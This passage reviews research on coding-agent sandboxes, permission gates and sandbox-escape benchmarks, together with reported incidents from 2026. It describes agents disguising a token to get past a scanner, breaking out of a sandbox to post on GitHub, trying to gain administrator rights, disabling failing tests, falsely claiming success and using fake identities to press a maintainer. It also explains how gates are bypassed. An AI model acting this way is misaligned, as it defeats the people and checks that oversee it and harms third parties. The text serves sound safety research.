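About a third of the trials with complete records hit at least one limit. Agents that met a blocked site kept trying, with an average of 10.5 refused connections per trial and a maximum of 171. Some of these attempts came from package installers, which automatically retry failed downloads. When Linux refused a write to a read-only folder, no agent repeated the attempt.

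More often, agents looked for another way to do the job. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest permission level and read all 200 records. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. They attribute 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source after the usual download failed. The success rate held up on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

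An agent can also get around a restriction and still fail the task. One task requires an add-on to R, a statistics language. In 31 of 36 trials, the sandbox blocked R's main download sites, and agents tried other sources until they found the add-on in a permitted Linux repository. Their calculations were right in all but two trials. But each agent had installed the add-on where only its own script could find it, so the grader couldn't load it and all 36 trials failed.

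An agent that knew the limits in advance might have wasted less effort. Real harnesses often explain refusals, so Boundary-Bench may overstate how much finished work a well-designed product would lose.

### Four ways of guarding the same agents

Li compared gates instead of sandboxes. Ten models each attempted 19 tasks, nine containing an attack and ten harmless, under four arrangements: no gate, the gate from the open-source agent Roo Code, a remote model that judged each command, and ShellPlan, Li's own gate based on exact rules. All three gates started from the same permissions. Nobody was available to approve commands that a gate referred for review, so those commands didn't run.

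| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks finished (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6.06 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

Roo Code's gate reduced the number of finished tasks by nine and stopped hardly any attacks, whereas the model judge reduced it by six and stopped most attacks.

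ShellPlan stopped every attack, but agents also finished the fewest harmless tasks with it. Much of that loss comes from the choice of tasks. Six of the ten harmless tasks were standard development work, and on these agents finished 49 of 60 runs with ShellPlan, compared with 53 without a gate and 50 with the model judge. The prompts for the other four tasks asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to see whether the model could recover from a refusal. Agents finished 25 of those 40 runs with ShellPlan and all 40 without a gate.

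### Why stronger models recovered from refusals

Li classifies six of the ten models as frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3. The other four are smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The frontier models with ShellPlan finished all 36 standard runs and 20 of the 24 runs with requests for unsupported features. The smaller models finished 18 of their 40 harmless runs with ShellPlan, compared with 33 without a gate.

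To recover from a refusal, the model has to work out from ShellPlan's reason code which part of the command caused it, think of another way to get the same result, and write that correctly before its turns run out. For example, ShellPlan doesn't support the tilde, a shorthand for the user's home folder. A model that knows the shell well can easily write out the folder's full path instead.

Even without a gate, the smaller models failed seven of their 24 standard runs, while the frontier models failed none. Li didn't test which step caused the failures, but a model that already struggles with a task will probably struggle more when it also has to rewrite its commands.

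ShellPlan referred at least one command in 54 of the 100 harmless runs. Agents changed their shell command in 38 of these and finished 36, in some cases by using the harness's file reader instead of the shell. Agents should therefore lose fewer tasks to exact rules as models improve, at least when the commands have a simpler equivalent. Better models still won't be able to finish tasks that need something the rules forbid, like the seven in Boundary-Bench.

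### Replaying real agent sessions

Tasks designed for a test may not resemble everyday work, so Li also measured how often ShellPlan interrupts ordinary commands. ShellPlan referred 12 of 161 read-only commands (7.5%) for review, while Mistral Vibe's gate referred 28. ShellPlan was the only gate that let through none of the 316 commands that do more than read. Describing each tool in detail evidently lets a gate permit more harmless commands and fewer harmful ones.

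Li then replayed 60 recorded sessions of agents working on real software projects, with the method and predictions fixed in advance. In the 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 reading steps (75.2%), and Codex's gate admitted 73.0% of the same steps.

The other 12 sessions came from an agent called OpenHands, and ShellPlan admitted none of their 108 reading steps. All 345 commands in those sessions began by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support, so it referred every one.

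That habit and one unlisted tool, `nl`, which numbers the lines of a file, account for 198 of the 221 reading steps that ShellPlan referred across both sets. Li proposes adding a specification for `nl` and having ShellPlan track the current folder. Tracking the folder needs some care, because Git's behavior depends on the settings of the folder it runs in. Still, these two fairly small additions could remove most of the interruptions, and the same gate can look practical or useless depending on how a particular agent writes its commands.

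These figures cover only reading. In the mode that allows changes to the project, ShellPlan accepted only two of 20 commands that altered ordinary project files, or four under looser rules. Codex's sandbox accepted all 20. ShellPlan's refusals would affect an agent that edits files through the shell, but might make little difference to one that uses the harness's own editing tools.

### The harm that restrictions prevent

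Davidovich and colleagues say Boundary-Bench measures how much restrictions reduce the work agents finish, "not their effectiveness as security". A fair comparison needs both measurements, and SABER, the benchmark of risky development requests described earlier, provides them.

Caper, the system that runs a command before judging it, reduced harm there by 13 points and finished work by about nine. Wu and colleagues report that the agent declined or stopped to ask before doing any harm in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. Claude Code's auto mode reduced finished work by more and prevented less harm.

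Every SABER task gives the agent an opportunity to cause harm, so the drawbacks of caution look smaller there than they would in ordinary work, where attacks are presumably much rarer. Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an attack and that Li's success rates hold. Over 15,000 tasks, ShellPlan would prevent about one attack that the model judge would miss, but it would leave roughly 1,900 more harmless tasks unfinished than the judge would. Few users would accept that tradeoff unless the attack were disastrous.

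On standard tasks, however, the six frontier models finished all 36 runs with ShellPlan and 35 with the model judge, so there was no such trade-off. Whether exact rules are worth any loss in finished work depends mostly on how capable the model is and how unusual its commands are.

### Attention and the temptation to switch protection off

In everyday use, a person could have approved the harmless commands that ShellPlan referred, and the agents would have finished more work. But ShellPlan made 101 referrals in the 100 harmless runs, compared with 20 for Roo Code's gate and 19 for the model judge. None of the scores count the time or attention needed to answer these referrals.

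*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. Some 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly better at checking actions before approving them.

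Users may give the least scrutiny to requests for read-only access. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds, and a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee, who sometimes skips permissions, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, so users may be less careful than they report.

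Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Users may have few good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most rely on frequent prompts, while the others tend to give users little control over what happens instead.

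A benchmark that keeps the gate on for every task doesn't measure the effect of users turning it off. In Li's test, attacks succeeded 68.9% of the time without a gate, 6.7% with the model judge and never with ShellPlan. If users grew tired of ShellPlan and turned it off for one task in ten, attacks would succeed about as often as with a model judge that stayed on.

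## Testing whether agents find these routes themselves

In most of the tests described so far, somebody other than the agent came up with the dangerous command. Li's live trials with ParseGap, for example, asked the model directly for the test commands. A capable agent might also find a way around its restrictions by itself. Testing for that is difficult because it involves three separate questions:

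- Does the gate stop the commands it should stop?
- Can the agent find a way around the restrictions when someone tells it to?
- Does it look for one unasked when something blocks it during an ordinary task?

A model that can escape from a sandbox when asked may never try to while fixing a bug. If the agent never tries to get around a gate, the test provides no evidence that the gate works. A model that fails to escape when asked may still be able to, because it may have refused to try.

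### Whether the protections hold

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the built-in protections of six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme, an open-source agent. Each of the 23 coding tasks begins with an honest request from the user, but the researchers planted misleading material where the agent would find it. In one task, maintenance notes present emptying a job queue as a necessary repair step. The agent can complete every task without following the planted instructions.

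The researchers used the same model, GLM-5.2, for every run. Where a harness allowed it, they ran each task ten times with a protection on and ten times with it off. After each of the 2,500 runs, checks outside the agent's container determined whether the agent had completed the task and whether the attacker had achieved anything.

| Protection | Attack checks met, off | Attack checks met, on | Task checks passed, off | Task checks passed, on |
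|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
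| Filter for injected instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Results differed widely between harnesses, which the averages don't show. Limits on file locations reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex, which enforces them through its sandbox, but made no difference in Claude Code, where attack success stayed at 97.5%. A list of permitted commands reduced attack success to 18.3% in Qwen Code but only to 95.0% in gptme.

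The list of forbidden commands worked surprisingly well, given that Chen and Lin found most such lists incomplete. But the planted instructions required specific steps, such as copying a signing key, and were the same whether the rules were on or off. An attacker who knew the rules could have asked for different steps.

The figures also depend on how readily GLM-5.2 follows planted instructions. In the read-only tasks, attacks rarely succeeded even without the protection, so it had little to prevent. ParseGap avoids this problem by sending each command directly to the gate.

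In one run with Qwen Code, the gate blocked a checking program that the planted text described as required. The agent finished the real work and then ran the same program through Python, which the rules permitted. The run passed every check of the task and also met all of the attacker's goals. In another run, the agent completed the task without the program. The gate failed in the first run, but the planted text's description of the program as required had prompted the agent's workaround.

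Zhu and colleagues also compared automatic approval with a second model that reviewed permission requests. Automatic approval raised the share of task checks passed from 77.1% to 95.4%, and the share of attack checks met from 29.2% to 95.6%.

### Whether a reviewer respects permission

A gate can stop an attack for the wrong reason. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by placing each of fifty operations, such as a refund or a code deployment, in four situations. The user's authorization covers the operation in only two of them. Everything else about the operation stays the same, including any amount or recipient, so a reviewer can't pass by simply rejecting every refund.

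They tried several answer formats with a small reviewing model, Qwen3.5-9B. Two of the formats prevented all 80 forbidden operations in one run, so a test that counted only prevented attacks would have rated them equally. But one format let 71 of the 80 permitted operations go ahead, and the other only ten. The second format required a longer, structured answer, which the software often couldn't read, and the operation was blocked whenever that happened. Of the 80 forbidden operations, 58 were blocked for this reason and only 22 because the model refused them.

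Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software, the larger Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer eliminated that error, but the second reviewer also rejected 171 permitted requests.

Jing and colleagues gave the reviewers all the evidence about permission in one place. In a coding session, that evidence is scattered through the conversation and often vague, like the request to "clean up the PR" that Claude Code's classifier misread. Reviewers would therefore probably do worse in a coding session than they did in this study.

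### Whether an agent can get out when told to

SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford published in March 2026, tests whether a model can break out of a container. The agent gets a shell inside the container, usually with administrator rights there, and is told to escape. It is also told that the container has a weakness, but not which one. To succeed, it has to read a text file stored outside the container.

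The container runs inside a virtual machine, which also holds the file. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the virtual machine is hardened, so an agent that gets out of the container still can't reach real systems.

The 18 scenarios in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cover three layers. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers; eight involve the runtime, which starts and configures each container; and six involve the kernel. The paper groups its results by difficulty, from 1 to 5. The large models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2, which consist largely of configuration mistakes. Levels 3 to 5 include known flaws in the runtime and the kernel. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their attempts at level 3, and no model in the original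 test succeeded at levels 4 or 5.

That changed within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the model's attempts to break out. The newer models had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times that of the original ones, so the improvement isn't entirely due to better models. The public scenarios are now too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

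Some of the low scores reflect refusals or early stopping. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at the start and stopped before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made it a weaker agent, but the refusals could also have contributed.

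The container escapes depend on a configuration mistake or a known flaw, but an agent can misuse a reading tool that is working as its manual describes, as when `sort` writes a file or Git starts a pager. Any process this starts usually stays inside the sandbox. A model could fail every kernel scenario and still know what every option of `sort` does.

For reading tools, the best evidence on the second question comes from attacks that models wrote to test gates. Many of these attacks got past CARE, but none got past ShellPlan. Models can evidently find these routes when asked, but their success depends heavily on the gate.

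### What blocked agents do unasked

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the best controlled evidence on the third question. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 ordinary bug-fixing tasks and breaks the environment in one of twelve ways, for instance by making the source folder read-only. The researchers tested eight models over 19,371 runs in total.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder owned by the administrator. Within five steps, the system had blocked its edit, shown it who owned the folder and blocked its attempt to change the permissions. By then, the agent had enough information to know that it needed outside help, but it kept retrying the edit. It also tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test, and it stopped only when its budget ran out.

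For each kind of obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must observe to know that it is stuck. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents made those observations in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third continued until they reached the step limit.

In 3.89% of these runs, the agent made at least one unsafe request, such as guessing a password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test. The share was 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and lower for the rest. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

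When the researchers gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs with such requests fell to 0.68%. They also added instructions on when to use it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. The tool had a small downside, since in ten runs the agent handed over a problem that would have gone away if it had retried.

Chen and colleagues counted five kinds of unsafe request, but none involves using a reading tool to start another program, so their figures don't measure how often agents do that. The obstacles in their study also looked like ordinary system faults. A gate's refusal makes it clearer to the agent that somebody has forbidden the action, which might make a workaround either less likely or more obviously wrong.

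*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gave three agents tasks with explicit prohibitions. In one set of tasks, a server refuses the agent's request, and the documentation describes an older route marked "do not use". In others, the temptation is a powerful access token or a destructive shortcut. The agents ran with their permission prompts turned off, but a separate filter blocked and recorded forbidden requests to the server.

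With the filter on, agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 steps, and the filter stopped every forbidden request. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Three happened when the project had no rules file and two when it had one. Dhuri wanted to find out whether such a file changes agents' behavior, but five attempts are too few to tell.

### How the wording of a test changes the result

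An agent's instructions can determine whether it looks for a way around a rule. In an experiment from *Invitations to Search* (2026), agents asked only to write clean code never bypassed the rule in 30 trials. Agents encouraged to explore while respecting the rules bypassed it in three of 30, a difference that could be due to chance. Another prompt, optimized to encourage bypassing, combined a character description with permissive language. Agents given that prompt bypassed the rule in all 50 trials.

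Tests should therefore separate trials with such encouragement from trials without it. A researcher who wants to know what agents do unasked can easily suggest the route in the prompt accidentally.

A prompt that lists what the agent may do can also distort a test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for, warns that an agent given such a list only has to check its actions against it. Users seldom provide one, so a good result on such a test may not carry over to normal work.

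### What the laboratories and AISI have reported

Controlled tests measure how often a behavior occurs under chosen conditions. Reports from real use are less systematic but can reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one case, its instructions were to post some results only to the company's Slack workspace, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on were to post on GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. The conflicting instructions may explain why it chose GitHub, but neither called for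 getting past the sandbox.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a login token, so the model disguised the token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI noticed these cases because it was monitoring a limited group of internal users. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model started a second Codex session with the permission checks turned off, although its task didn't require that.

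OpenAI has also reported on its monitoring of internal coding agents more generally. According to IT Brief Australia, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, so the number is a poor guide to how often agents work around restrictions unasked. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, but this is a fairly easy standard because employees report only what they notice.

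Anthropic says it found rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards while monitoring internal use. It also found the model less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported a similar improvement in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But Socket points out that OpenAI's own documentation describes outside tests in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

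### The incidents of summer 2026

Three organizations disclosed that agents had exceeded their intended limits during cybersecurity tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July, Anthropic's to 30 July and AISI's to 4 August. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's case, experimental agents got around restrictions, set up unauthorized communication channels and reached systems outside the test environment.

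AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for 122 runs in total. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents caused real harm.

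AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, after some of the activity had taken place. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

No agent escaped its sandbox, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But some agents exceeded their scope even when they had all the information they needed. AISI can't yet say when they understood that their targets were real.

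These incidents fall between the second and third questions. AISI had told the agents to attack something, but not to attack real people and projects. The incidents are good evidence that a persistent model may choose means its operators never considered, but they don't show how likely a coding agent is to do so when a gate refuses an ordinary command.

### Telling a mistake from a deliberate detour

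Researchers can rarely tell from a single command why an agent ran it. An agent that uses the output option of `sort` may just be saving a result. But if the gate has already refused to let it write that file, the command looks much more like an attempt to get around the refusal. Researchers therefore need to record what the agent had learned before it acted. ImpasseBench does this by marking the step at which the agent has enough evidence to stop.

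A useful test has to distinguish attempts to get around the rules from retrying or looking for another way to do the job, neither of which is wrong in itself. Refused connections made up 90.5% of the blocked actions that Davidovich and colleagues recorded under their strictest limits, mostly because agents kept retrying.

An agent's own explanation can help, as with the disguised login token, but it isn't reliable enough to be the main measure. In SandboxEscapeBench, DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 86.7% of the failed runs that researchers examined. Dhuri and Zhu et al. also rely on records that the agent couldn't change, such as server logs and the final state of files.

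For the first question, the most important measure is which programs started, which files changed and what left the machine. For the third, failed attempts matter too, because a strong sandbox might prevent all such effects even if the agent spends an hour trying to get out. A score based only on effects would make that agent look perfectly well behaved. Chen and colleagues count unsafe requests even if the system refused them, and Dhuri's filter recorded what it blocked.

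Harmless tasks that resemble the harmful ones help show whether a system is too cautious. ImpasseBench includes temporary faults that disappear when the agent retries, so an agent that gives up at the first error does badly. Jing and colleagues use permitted operations to test reviewers for the same problem, and Wu and colleagues use safe twins to test gates.

### What models already know from public catalogs

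GTFOBins has been public since 2018, so current models have probably seen its entries in training. A model that reproduces an entry may be remembering it rather than discovering it. The difference hardly matters for protecting a machine, because a remembered route works as well as a new one. It matters more for predicting whether a model would find a feature that no catalog lists.

SandboxEscapeBench has the same limitation, since all its scenarios use known weaknesses with known solutions. AISI keeps a private set of tests. Marchand and colleagues gave two models a hint naming the weakness, to measure finding the weakness separately from exploiting it. The hint roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 once it had a reasonable budget.

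Tests built from real incidents can also become training material. OpenAI's revised system card for Astra explains which tests the company built after training, and how one of the others relates to training and to the July incident. Readers need to know this because a model may do well on a situation it has practiced but badly on a slightly different one.

### Isolating the test

When researchers test whether agents find unexpected routes, they have to assume that the agents might find some in the test itself. While developing SandboxEscapeBench, its researchers discovered four unintended ways out, including default login details that they had left in the virtual machine. They closed these and read the records of successful runs to check for others.

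Dhuri reports similar slips. The test software left four companies' API keys where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four. No agent used another company's key. In three runs, an agent listed the container's running processes. Two of the lists showed the command that ran the whole experiment, and the third showed the filter. An agent that realizes it is in an experiment may behave differently.

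Runs can also affect one another. One agent in AISI's test left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind. The ten runs with unsanctioned actions therefore weren't independent. AISI now plans finer limits on network access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules.

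### What to publish, and when

Full records make a result easier for other researchers to check. Dhuri published every transcript and script, and Chen and colleagues plan to release all their runs. Publishing such records carries little risk when the agent was attacking a mock server or trying to edit a read-only folder.

Li is withholding the details of the startup flaw in Codex because it is a working route through a product that people use. AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left on GitHub and to notify the users involved. For SandboxEscapeBench, AISI released only scenarios based on known kinds of weakness.

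When researchers withhold details, outsiders can't repeat the test and users can't tell whether the flaw affects them. Researchers can reduce these problems by publishing the affected version, the kind of effect and the number of trials immediately, and the method after the vendor has shipped a fix. Waiting for a fix becomes harder to justify if the vendor doesn't act on the report, as Manifold found with Hermes.
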